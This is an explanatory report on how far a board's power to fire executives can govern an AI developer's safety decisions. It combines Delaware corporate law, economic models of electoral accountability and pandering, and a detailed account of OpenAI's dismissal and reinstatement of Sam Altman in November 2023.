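# Can a board that can fire executives constrain an AI developer's safety decisions?

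## What a board can decide, forbid and punish

A board of directors has legal authority over a company and appoints the chief executive and other officers, who run it from day to day. At a company that builds advanced AI models, these officers make choices that can put outsiders at risk, such as whether to release a model that could help a criminal break into computer systems. The board can control such a choice beforehand by setting rules or withholding permission, or it can leave the choice to the chief executive and dismiss them if they choose badly. The power to dismiss is real but uncertain. The board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within days.

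### Directors, officers and the law

Delaware law matters most here because many American technology companies are Delaware corporations, and so is OpenAI's nonprofit. The state's corporate statute applies to nonprofits in largely the same way as to businesses, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding document) provides otherwise. Every other US state has an equivalent, according to Open Casebook, a legal textbook. Shareholders elect the directors and can normally remove them by majority vote, but they do not manage the company.

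A director cannot make board decisions alone. By default, a majority of the board is a quorum and a majority of those present carries the vote, so three votes can be enough on a board of seven. The directors can meet by conference call, or act without a meeting if they all consent in writing. They can also delegate their powers to a committee of one or more directors. The committee cannot change the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or take over matters on which shareholders must vote, but it can otherwise have the board's full authority. For example, the board could give a two-person safety committee a binding veto over model releases.

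Section 142, which covers officers, is looser. It requires no particular titles; according to *Delaware Does and Doesn't Define Officer*, a legal blog post, a company could call its most senior officer "Le Grand Fromage". The bylaws or the board determine how the company chooses its officers and how long they serve. An officer stays until a successor takes over or the officer resigns or is removed, and the board fills the vacancy unless the bylaws provide otherwise. Section 142 does not expressly give the board the power to remove officers. That power comes from the bylaws and from the board's general authority under section 141(a). The State of Delaware's plain-language guide, *The Delaware Way*, lists hiring and firing executives among the board's business decisions, along with long-term plans and strategy.

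A board's authority to dismiss a chief executive and its authority to forbid a release usually come from the same source. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson write in *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that the law makes the board responsible for the business and that the chief executive is its delegate.

Courts rarely tell a board how to use this authority. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess directors who act with care, in good faith and mostly without conflicts of interest, even if their decision later looks unwise. Directors must critically read what management gives them, but section 141(e) protects them when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. Within wide limits, directors choose how much to decide themselves and how much to delegate.

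Formal authority, the right to decide, also differs from real authority, which is actual influence over the outcome. Real authority often lies with whoever has the information. Foley & Lardner's lawyers make a related distinction when they advise clients not to confuse legal control with actual power.

### Why boards delegate

Boards that may decide almost everything decide rather little, and the standard economic account of why comes from Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*. They studied organisations whose decision-makers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, and they broke a decision into four steps:

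- initiation: somebody proposes a course of action;
- ratification: somebody chooses which proposals go ahead;
- implementation: somebody carries them out;
- monitoring: somebody measures how the decision-makers performed and rewards them accordingly.

The same people usually initiate and implement decisions, and Fama and Jensen call these two steps "decision management". They call ratification and monitoring "decision control". They hypothesise that organisations of this type protect the people whose money is at stake by giving management and control of each decision to different people.

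Large organisations delegate decisions because of what Fama and Jensen call specific information, meaning detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on and is scattered across the organisation. An engineer who has spent weeks testing a model knows things about it that will not fit into a briefing for directors, and it is easier to let such engineers propose and carry out decisions than to move everything they know to the top. Somebody else then has to check their decisions. The board is at the top of this system of checks, and in Fama and Jensen's account it always has the power to hire, fire and pay the top managers and to ratify and monitor important decisions.

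The knowledge needed to check decisions is also scattered, so the board delegates many control functions along with most management functions. A chief executive may then ratify what the staff propose while the directors only monitor. Monitoring includes rewarding managers, and dismissal belongs to it as a negative reward. Fama and Jensen say that a board is an effective means of control only if it restricts the discretion of individual top managers. A board that monitors but never ratifies uses half of the system they describe, and it is unclear whether that half restricts top managers enough.

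Applying their theory to AI safety also requires some care. They infer that the arrangement works from its survival in companies, partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits, but that survival is at best evidence that it keeps costs down and investors reasonably safe. They also analyse only organisations that depend on voluntary contracts, and a third party harmed by a released model usually has no contract with the developer.

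A later critique, *Owners vs executives and decisions vs control*, rejects the vocabulary altogether. It argues that boards themselves decide the main goals, and that people can control only how a plan unfolds and what results from it. The critique presents no new data, but it has a point about safety rules. Directors who write a rule for all future releases are making a decision themselves rather than ratifying a proposal from below.

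### Four powers over one release

A board can decide in advance what conditions a model must meet before the developer sells access to it. It could adopt a rule like the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, under which OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks. The board can set such a rule before anyone knows which models it will affect, and doesn't have to meet on the day of a release to apply it. But somebody still has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and that may be the executive who wants the release.

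If a release requires board approval, the directors themselves decide whether the model is released, and it does not go out until they vote for it. A board that is too divided or badly informed to act therefore stops the release by default. If the board had only a right to object, its inaction would let the release through.

After the release, the directors can still order the company to withdraw the model. This ends use through the company's service but does not undo what users have already done. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), withdrawal has little effect because people can keep running the copies they downloaded.

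A board can dismiss the chief executive over the release of a model. Dismissal changes who makes the next decision, but the model stays on sale until the board or a new chief executive separately orders its withdrawal. The board can also withdraw the model and keep the chief executive.

Setting the rule and approving the release are forms of ex-ante control, which takes hold before a decision has effect. Dismissal is the penalty in ex-post accountability, which means having to answer for a decision after taking it. Reversal fits neither category neatly, because it comes after the release but before any harm that further use would cause, and it doesn't require finding anyone at fault. It is still a decision right (the right to make, block, delay or reverse a particular decision), which makes it more like approval than dismissal.

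### What it means to answer for a decision

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability more narrowly than ordinary use does: an actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens, a public administration scholar, was writing about the European Union, but his definition also fits company boards well. The chief executive is the actor, the board is the forum, and dismissal is the heaviest consequence the board can impose.

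On this definition, the possibility of a sanction is enough. A board that has never fired anyone can still hold its chief executive to account, but a body that receives monthly safety briefings and can do nothing in response cannot. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective because the account comes after the conduct, but he adds that people who expect to be judged adjust their conduct beforehand. Any case for relying on dismissal alone depends on that adjustment, because the model has already been released by the time the board fires anyone.

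Bovens uses "control" as the wider term, covering orders, directives, laws and financial incentives as well as accountability. He counts a veto among the consequences an accountability forum may impose, as when ministers have to defend their position to a parliamentary committee before a meeting in Brussels and may have to change it. This report instead classes a veto over a model release as ex-ante control, because it stops the release in advance, and that timing matters more than the discussion around it.

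Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who did what. One way around this is to make the person at the top answer for everyone and let that person discipline subordinates. A board can therefore dismiss a chief executive over a release without finding out which engineer misread which test. But Bovens warns, in discussing public officials, that the penalty may be out of proportion to what the person at the top did. Directors who feel that unfairness may well hesitate to fire anyone.

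### The safety decisions of an AI developer

If a safety decision is any choice that changes the risk a model poses, releasing a model is one of many. The headings of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover how much risk to accept, which mitigations to apply, how to detect and handle critical incidents, how to manage security, what to report about each model, who is responsible for what, and how to change the framework itself. OpenAI (2026) published it in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU, and said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation. Under that older framework, a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development even if the company doesn't plan to release it, so continuing a training run can also be a safety decision.

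Executives make most of the large decisions on this list. In the process OpenAI describes in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend deployment, further testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership then makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

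The voluntary White House accord that several AI companies signed in September 2026 is similar. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, company staff monitor models during training and deployment, and an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the controls work. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the committee monitors decisions but does not ratify them. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, likewise divides responsibility for risk among five levels. ASIS International, a security professionals' association, lists the supervisory body first and executive management second.

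The table below shows roughly who makes each decision. It is inferred from these documents and from Fama and Jensen's point that boards keep the major policy initiatives for themselves, and companies will differ.

| Safety decision | Who normally takes it | The board's usual part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopting or changing the safety framework | Executives, sometimes with the board | May vote on it, since it comes up rarely |
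| Starting a very large training run | Executives | Sees it mainly as strategy and spending |
| Continuing a run after a worrying test result | Executives, on advice from safety staff | Oversight |
| Releasing a major model | Executives, on advice from safety staff | Oversight, in some companies with a right to delay |
| Using a new model inside the company | Research and engineering managers | Hears of it in reports, if at all |
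| Adjusting a safeguard on a model in use | Engineers and product staff | Hears of it if something goes wrong |
| Containing an incident | Security staff, then executives | Receives a report, often afterwards |

The decisions near the top of the table are few and easy to put on an agenda, while those near the bottom are frequent and taken by people who may never meet a director. The frequent decisions are not necessarily less dangerous, because loosening a filter on a model that millions of people already use could matter more than releasing a new one. No board could approve each of them. This is an argument for the power to dismiss, since a chief executive who fears losing the job has a reason to watch decisions that the directors will never see. It only works if people lower in the organisation share that fear and if news of bad decisions reaches the top.

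A board that could only remove executives would be unusual. Unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, directors who may fire the chief executive may also write the rules, vote on the release or order the model withdrawn, though they may never do so. The question is which safety decisions would change if the only power the directors used in practice was dismissing the person responsible.

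## How the threat of dismissal could govern a safety decision

A chief executive who expects to lose the job over a reckless release may decide against it, and the board then gets the result it wants without deciding anything. Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model before the safety staff have finished testing it. No company rule forbids this, and the directors have not asked to approve the release. But the chief executive knows they would object if they found out, and thinks they might fire whoever was responsible. Keeping the job matters more to the chief executive than releasing the model a month early, so the chief executive waits for the tests, and the directors may never learn that an early release was considered.

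If this works reliably, removal power (the legal right to dismiss) can control safety decisions, in some respects better than approval can. Directors don't have to understand every test result, because the decision stays with the executive, who already has the detailed knowledge that Fama and Jensen consider so hard to pass upwards. No release has to wait for a board meeting. The threat of dismissal also affects how executives respond to events that are too sudden for the board to discuss first. In *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, Ferejohn (1986) credits the political scientist V. O. Key with the similar point that politicians who expect voters to judge them on results will use their own initiative when something unexpected happens between elections. Likewise, an executive who will have to answer for the outcome has a reason to respond well to an attack that nobody foresaw and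 no safety rule covers.

### Six premises

For this to work in general, six things have to be true:

1. The board learns of the decision.
2. The board judges the decision by its safety and is willing to act.
3. The board can make a dismissal last.
4. The executive values the post more than the decision.
5. The penalty comes in time to matter.
6. A successor would decide differently.

A board that finds out about only half of the bad decisions can still deter them if the penalty is heavy enough. But deterrence depends on the chance that the board finds out multiplied by the chance that it then acts, so there is no deterrent if either chance is zero.

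A threat of dismissal is credible when the executive believes the board will carry it out, so that belief matters as much as the board's actual willingness to fire. A board that would not fire an executive can still restrain one who thinks it would, at least until someone tests it. If a board is willing to fire but seems reluctant, it will end up dismissing people it could have deterred.

### The arithmetic of a launch

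Suppose an executive values launching a model early at 10 and keeping their job at 100, counting money, prestige and anything else they care about. Suppose also that the board has a 50% chance of discovering what happened and, if it does, a 10% chance of firing the executive. The expected penalty for launching early is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5. That is less than the 10 gained, so the executive goes ahead with the launch.

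If the board is instead 30% likely to act on what it discovers, the expected penalty rises to 15 and the executive holds the model back. The executive's decision changes at 20%, where the expected penalty equals the gain. The board's legal powers, the model and the test results are the same in each case. Better information alone would not have been enough, because even if a board only 10% likely to act discovered every early launch, the expected penalty would rise only to 10, the same as the gain.

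Competition can undo the deterrent. If a rival is about to release a similar model, being first may be worth 20 instead of 10. The expected penalty of 15 is then too small, and the board would have to be more than 40% likely to fire the executive after discovering an early launch. If being first is worth 60, even firing the executive every time would not be enough, because the board discovers only half of the early launches and the expected penalty is therefore only 50.

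Competition can also weaken the threat of dismissal. An executive whom a rival would hire immediately might lose 60 instead of 100 by being fired. With the 30% board, the expected penalty falls to 9, so the executive goes ahead even with the original launch, which is worth 10.

Directors may also fire an executive for falling behind. Suppose that holding the model back carries a 10% chance of dismissal for being too slow. Launching then avoids an expected loss of 10 in addition to bringing the original gain of 10. The total of 20 exceeds the expected penalty of 15, so the executive does better by launching. The argument therefore requires the board to judge decisions by their safety, not merely to be strict.

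Harm to outsiders affects this calculation only if the executive cares about it or if it makes the board more likely to find out and act. The most the board can take away is the executive's job, however large the harm.

### What a board has to tolerate

Economists developed this kind of reasoning for elections, where voters can remove a politician but cannot make the politician's decisions themselves. *The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973) assumes that all voters want the same level of public spending and that the politician gains by spending more. The politician overpays contractors, who return part of the gain, for example through campaign contributions or promises of future employment. Voters set a limit and re-elect the politician only if spending stays within it.

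The politician can take as much as possible now and lose office, or take less and stay. Let M be the most a politician can gain from overspending in one term, A the smaller gain that the voters' limit allows, S the official salary and w the pay available outside politics. Let d be the present value of one unit of income that arrives a term later. With one more term in prospect, the politician respects the limit if

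M − A < d(M + S − w).

The left side is what the politician gives up now, and the right side is what losing office would cost later. Voters want A to be as small as possible, but if they push it too low the politician will grab M and leave. The lowest gain they can enforce is roughly

A = (1 − d)M + d(w − S).

If M is 100, the salary 20, outside pay 60 and d 0.8, then A is 52, so voters suffer about half the abuse they would with no control. If outside pay rises to 100, A rises to 84. Longer terms also weaken control because they delay the loss of office, which reduces d. Barro concludes that electoral control is "only partially effective", even when many people want the job.

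An executive at an AI developer who takes more risk than the board would like is the counterpart of a politician who overspends in Barro's model. A board that relies on dismissal alone can't demand perfect caution, because an executive who gets too little from staying will prefer one large gamble. The model also gives some reason for optimism, because control is stronger when the politician expects office to become more lucrative relative to outside work. Similarly, an executive who expects to run a much larger and more powerful company in five years has a lot to lose by being fired today.

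A politician in the last term before retirement has no re-election to lose, so voters lose control and the politician takes the maximum, M. Barro mentions a remedy that Becker and Stigler had proposed, a pension that depends on good conduct. A company could do something similar with shares that an executive forfeits on dismissal. This would help less with a chief executive who thinks everything depends on one particular AI model, because the current decision is then effectively the last term, even if the executive has no plan to retire.

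An executive may be motivated by a wish to leave a legacy rather than by office or money. *The Politician and the Judge*, a later article that compares elected officials with officials whom nobody can remove, departs from Barro and Ferejohn by adding this motive. The article is about government, but the motive is easy to imagine in somebody who hopes to be remembered for building a historic AI system. Such an executive might launch the system even if it meant being dismissed, in which case the premise that the post matters more to them than the decision is false.

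### Judging results that depend on luck

Unlike Barro's voters, who can see what the politician spends, Ferejohn's voters see only how well things turn out, which depends on the politician's effort multiplied by luck. The politician learns how lucky the term will be before choosing how hard to work. The voters set a threshold K and re-elect the politician if the result reaches it.

A lucky politician does just enough to reach K, the threshold set by the voters, while an unlucky one would have to work so hard that keeping office isn't worth it, so makes no effort and accepts defeat. Voters get little effort if they set K too low, but the politician gives up more often if they set it too high. In the simplest version, where luck is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and the burden of effort rises in proportion to effort, the politician still gives up half the time under the best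 threshold.

Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment on *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found a flaw in this solution. Voters do better with a threshold that starts strict and becomes more lenient over time than with Ferejohn's constant one, because it gets more effort from incumbents early on. Voters still have to judge results without seeing what produced them.

A board that judges safety by results has the same difficulty, because a careless release may do no visible harm for a year and a careful one may go wrong in a way nobody could have predicted. Like the politician who gives up, an executive who expects to be fired whatever happens may stop trying if a model turns out to be very hard to make safe, which is when the effort matters most. The directors can reduce the problem by considering how the executive made the decision as well as what followed, but they then need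 much more information.

Ferejohn also shows that voters have less control when a defeated politician has a good chance of returning to office. Dismissal is then a temporary loss, so voters cannot demand as much. A chief executive who expects staff and investors to force a reinstatement within days is in a similar position, which is why the argument needs a dismissal that lasts. In the model, a more valuable office makes voters better off, but in the simplest version this holds only up to a point, after which the additional value goes to the politician.

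Voters can lose all control over a politician when they disagree. In one version of the model, each voter cares only about a personal share of what the government produces. The politician needs to satisfy only a majority, so voters outside it lower their demands to get in, and the bidding continues until nobody demands anything and the politician does no work. They regain control if they agree to judge the politician by total output. Directors don't literally bid for shares of a release, so the extreme result does not carry over to a board. Still, if one director cares mainly about safety, another about revenue and another about keeping researchers, a chief executive has room to put together a friendly majority for almost any decision. A shared standard for unacceptable risk would make this harder.

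### Why a low number of dismissals is hard to read

Dismissals should be rare if the threat deters executives, but they will also be rare if nobody takes the board seriously. The table extends the launch example to 100 separate opportunities to launch early, each worth 10 to the executive, with a 50% chance of discovery and a loss of 100 from dismissal.

| Chance that the board acts on a discovery | Expected penalty | Early launches | Expected dismissals |
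| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| 18% | 9 | 100 | 9 |
| 30% | 15 | 0 | 0 |

A board with no control over its executives and a board with complete control both dismiss no one. Dismissals are most common when the threat of dismissal is almost strong enough to deter executives. If a board starts to fire more executives, it may be getting closer to effective control, and the dismissals will stop if it gets there. Dismissal rates alone are not enough to judge how much control a board has, because that also requires some idea of what the executives would have done if they could not be fired.

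Frequent dismissals are ambiguous too. In the simplest version of Ferejohn's model, voters use the best fixed threshold available to them but still remove the politician half the time, because they cannot observe how much luck affected the outcome.

The company's formal rules don't settle whether the threat of dismissal constrains its executives. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017), in *Accountability and Information in Elections*, show that identical institutions can produce different degrees of effective accountability, because a model of accountability can have more than one equilibrium (a stable pattern in which everybody's behaviour makes sense given everybody else's). Two AI developers could therefore have the same bylaws but differ in whether the chief executive fears the board.

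Changes in executives' decisions would be more useful evidence than a count of dismissals. For example, an executive might postpone a launch after a director asks about it, or become more cautious when a new majority joins the board. Internal messages in which staff discuss how the directors would react would also help. This evidence is harder to collect, however, and executives also postpone launches for many reasons unrelated to the board.

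### Dismissal as a way to find better people

Everything so far treats dismissal as a punishment that people try to avoid. Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, distinguishes sanctioning poor performance from selecting good types. His examples of accountability include chief executives and their boards. On the selection view, the board fires an executive because someone else would do the job better, and the warning to others is a side effect.

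The distinction explains why the argument needs a successor who would decide differently, even though deterrence does not strictly require one. Ferejohn assumes that all candidates are alike, and the threat still works because his voters lose nothing by replacing one politician with an identical one. But a board that fires a chief executive has to find a replacement and may lose staff and investors in the process. If the replacement would make the same decisions, the directors gain nothing by firing the first executive, and an executive who understands this has little reason to believe the threat.

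Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2018) summarise a related problem with punishing past conduct. Voters who look ahead will choose whoever they expect to serve them better, so they won't remove somebody purely as a penalty. A board might similarly forgive a reckless release by a chief executive who still seems the best person to run the company. Aruoba and colleagues point out that the conflict between punishing past conduct and choosing the best person for the future disappears if politicians differ in whether they are tempted to misbehave. Bad conduct is then evidence about future conduct, so dismissal both punishes the offender and makes way for someone likely to behave better.

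*Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) studies the long-run effects of using dismissal both to motivate incumbents and to select good ones. Its main setting is politics, though it also gives the example of a board firing a poorly performing chief executive. In the model, some politicians are good types who always make an effort, while the others are opportunists who like holding office and dislike effort. Each period, voters look at the incumbent's past performance, which reflects effort only imperfectly, and either keep the incumbent or draw a new politician at random.

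When effort is only a slight burden, performance is informative and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists always work hard. But the same conditions also allow bad equilibria, in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking. Voters in these equilibria sometimes replace an incumbent with a better-than-average record because they expect an opportunist with a good reputation to rely on it and start shirking. Politicians then have less reason to build a reputation, and high turnover and poor performance persist together indefinitely.

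More surprisingly, Kartik and colleagues find that when conditions are too weak for full discipline, voters replace every opportunist who takes office until they reach a good type, whom they keep for ever. Selection is therefore certain to succeed eventually, even though deterrence cannot fully work.

This is the best theoretical support for relying on removal power when executives are hard to deter. Removal still takes time to work, and the voters in the model identify opportunists by their disappointing results. At an AI developer, some of those results would be safety failures, and a board may not be able to tolerate many of them before it finds the right person. The model also assumes that good types exist and that each replacement is equally likely to be one. A board that picks the next chief executive from people the last one hired and promoted may face worse odds. On the other hand,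 directors can interview candidates and study their records, which the voters in the model cannot do.

### Decisions that look good to the board

A threat of dismissal strong enough to change decisions can also make them worse. In *Leadership and Pandering*, Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts (2001) model an executive who knows more than the voters and wants to be re-elected. They define pandering as adopting a policy that voters believe is good for them while knowing that another would be better. Snyder (2011) retells one of their examples. In 1950 Earl Warren, the governor of California, faced a difficult re-election campaign and proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear that they were not Communists. Seven months earlier he had denounced a similar oath for University of California faculty, and his later writings show that he expected the law to be ineffective.

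Whether leaders in this model pander depends on how competent they are, how good the challenger looks and how likely voters are to learn the consequences before the election. Snyder also describes later work by Ashworth and Shotts, in which voters keep a leader who did the popular thing unless they learn it was wrong, but keep one who did the unpopular thing only if they learn it was right. The popular choice is therefore safer for the leader when voters probably won't learn the truth before the election.

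If the board wants growth, an executive who delays a dangerous release has to show that harm would have followed, but the delay removes the evidence. The executive may therefore launch against his or her own judgement. If the board cares a great deal about safety, the executive might delay a famous model for a few weeks because the directors will notice, while doing nothing about a weakness in internal systems that they have never heard of. In both cases, the threat of dismissal makes the decision worse because the directors know less than the executive does.

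A more forgiving board might do better. Ashworth and Shotts found that news commentators who criticise a leader only on overwhelming evidence can sometimes reduce pandering, because the leader can do the right but unpopular thing without fearing mistaken criticism. By analogy, a board that fires only on very clear evidence would leave its chief executive freer to make honest judgements, but it would also deter fewer reckless ones, since the 30% in the launch example could easily fall to 10%.

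*The Politician and the Judge* weighs pandering, a cost of accountability, against the public's ability to discipline officials and screen out bad ones. Even if the threat of dismissal distorts some decisions, it may put better people in charge of all the later ones. Whether this benefit outweighs the distortion depends on the circumstances. *Reputation Effects and Incumbency (Dis)Advantage* (Kartik and Van Weelden, 2018) likewise finds that politicians' efforts to build a reputation can be good or bad for society.

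Pandering also makes it harder for the board to tell which executives to keep. If careful and careless executives both do whatever pleases the directors, their records will look alike. The board learns more from decisions an executive did not expect it to see, or from a choice the executive defended when the directors disliked it.

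## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and by the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back. Much of the evidence about those days emerged only later, because Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board in 2018, sued Altman and the company. Most of the people involved had testified by the time a jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

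### A business under a nonprofit board

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and reorganised in 2019 to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board still controlled the business, and its main responsibility was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms humans) benefits everyone. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so Microsoft, the largest investor in the business, could not vote the directors out.

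In early November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors who, according to OpenAI (2023), held no equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

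The independent directors could only tie a vote against the three insiders, so they needed an insider's vote to dismiss Altman. Sutskever, one of the insiders, had been considering dismissal for at least a year. In a deposition from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said it had not been feasible until several other directors left in quick succession. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board had the legal power to remove Altman throughout that year, but Sutskever did not think a majority would vote to do so.

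### From dismissal to return

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They announced the decision the next day, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that they had lost confidence in him. Altman also lost his seat on the board.

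Brockman also lost his board seat and his position as chair, but the directors expected him to stay on as president. He resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

The board had predicted a "seamless transition" under Murati, but Fortune (2023) reported that she moved to rehire Altman. The executive team told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if he did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever's deposition, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be true, but he did not think these qualified.

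That weekend the remaining directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival developer founded by former OpenAI leaders. Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the idea, and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

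Altman was negotiating his return at the same time. Field describes 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to an arrangement, but that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo it didn't work. He also thought the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. But on Sunday they publicly stood by the dismissal and then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

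Nadella offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman at Microsoft. The employees used this offer in a letter to the board, threatening to resign and join a new Microsoft subsidiary led by Altman and Brockman. They complained about the dismissal, how the board carried it out and the replacement of Murati. Field reports that more than 750 people signed. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a Bloomberg report, gives more than 700 out of about 770. By either count, at least nine in ten employees signed.

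Murati's signature was first on the letter. Altman had asked her during the night whether it was time to send it, so he at least knew about the campaign and had a say in its timing. She replied that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors did not care if everyone quit. By early Monday Sutskever had signed too, and Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning.

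On Tuesday 21 November, the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and two outsiders joined him, technology executive Bret Taylor as chair and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. In a message to staff about his return, which OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the company had lost no employees or customers. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board. But Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first, and the new board promised an independent review of what had happened.

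### Why the four directors acted

All the accounts from the directors who voted for the dismissal concern Altman's honesty, but they differ in emphasis. In their statement on the Sunday, the directors said that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company as their role required. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that there was "no single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes her also citing his manipulation of board processes and the concerns that two of his senior managers had brought to the directors.

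McCauley described "repeated crisis events" that she blamed on Altman's behaviour, and said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that she also spoke of a "toxic culture of lying". In testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra, she linked this to the nonprofit's purpose, saying the directors were increasingly unsure whether they had meaningful oversight of the business at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise.

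Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. According to Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, Sutskever had spent about a year collecting evidence and had talked to Murati about removing Altman.

Altman disputed all this. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* reports that he testified he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". The directors had learned late or incompletely about several matters, including the release of ChatGPT. If Altman is right, these were innocent failures of communication. A board that sees several such failures can stop trusting someone without proving intent, but it will struggle to persuade anyone else without that proof.

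Murati's position is the hardest to establish. According to Sutskever, she discussed Altman's removal with him and supplied much of the evidence. Isaac (2024) reported that she took concerns about Altman's leadership to the board in the weeks before the dismissal. She testified that Altman told different people opposite things, and that he had at times deceived her and undermined her in her job. But she also said that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

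Murati may have meant both. In September 2022 she had written Altman a list of complaints about constant panic and shifting priorities, with proposals for how he could improve. An executive who gives directors evidence against her chief executive may want them to restrain him rather than fire him. But Toner testified that the conversations with Murati were a significant factor in the decision to fire Altman, and that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her staff this.

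### A 52-page memo and its main source

Sutskever made the fullest case against Altman in a memo to the three independent directors. According to Toner, the process began when Sutskever approached her with his concerns. After some discussion, the independent directors, most likely through D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent 52 pages as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. On the first page he wrote that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever told the directors he thought they should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

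Most, perhaps all, of the screenshots in the memo about Altman came from Murati. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, Sutskever explained how he had come to believe several of his claims.

| Sutskever's claim | Where he got it | Whether he checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman had to leave Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran, for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap | He did not ask Lightcap |
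| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | He did not ask Brockman |
| Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior colleague, thought about a safety review | Murati, with screenshots | He did not ask Kwon |
| Altman subtly retaliated against Murati for her criticism | At least partly screenshots from Murati | He did not ask Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |
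| Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how he would run the company | His own experience | He was directly involved |

Sutskever said it had not occurred to him to speak to the people he named, and that he had fully believed Murati. In the memo he had suggested that the directors talk to some of them, but he didn't know whether anyone had. Looking back, he called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

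Murati later gave some of this evidence herself, under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. This appears to be the GPT-4 Turbo safety review mentioned in Sutskever's memo. Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

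The directors could also judge Altman from their own dealings with him. Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told them had advanced concerns they already held. So the memo was probably not the whole basis for the dismissal, but it was weak support for the decision if anyone challenged it, because much of it depended on a person who was campaigning for Altman's return within days.

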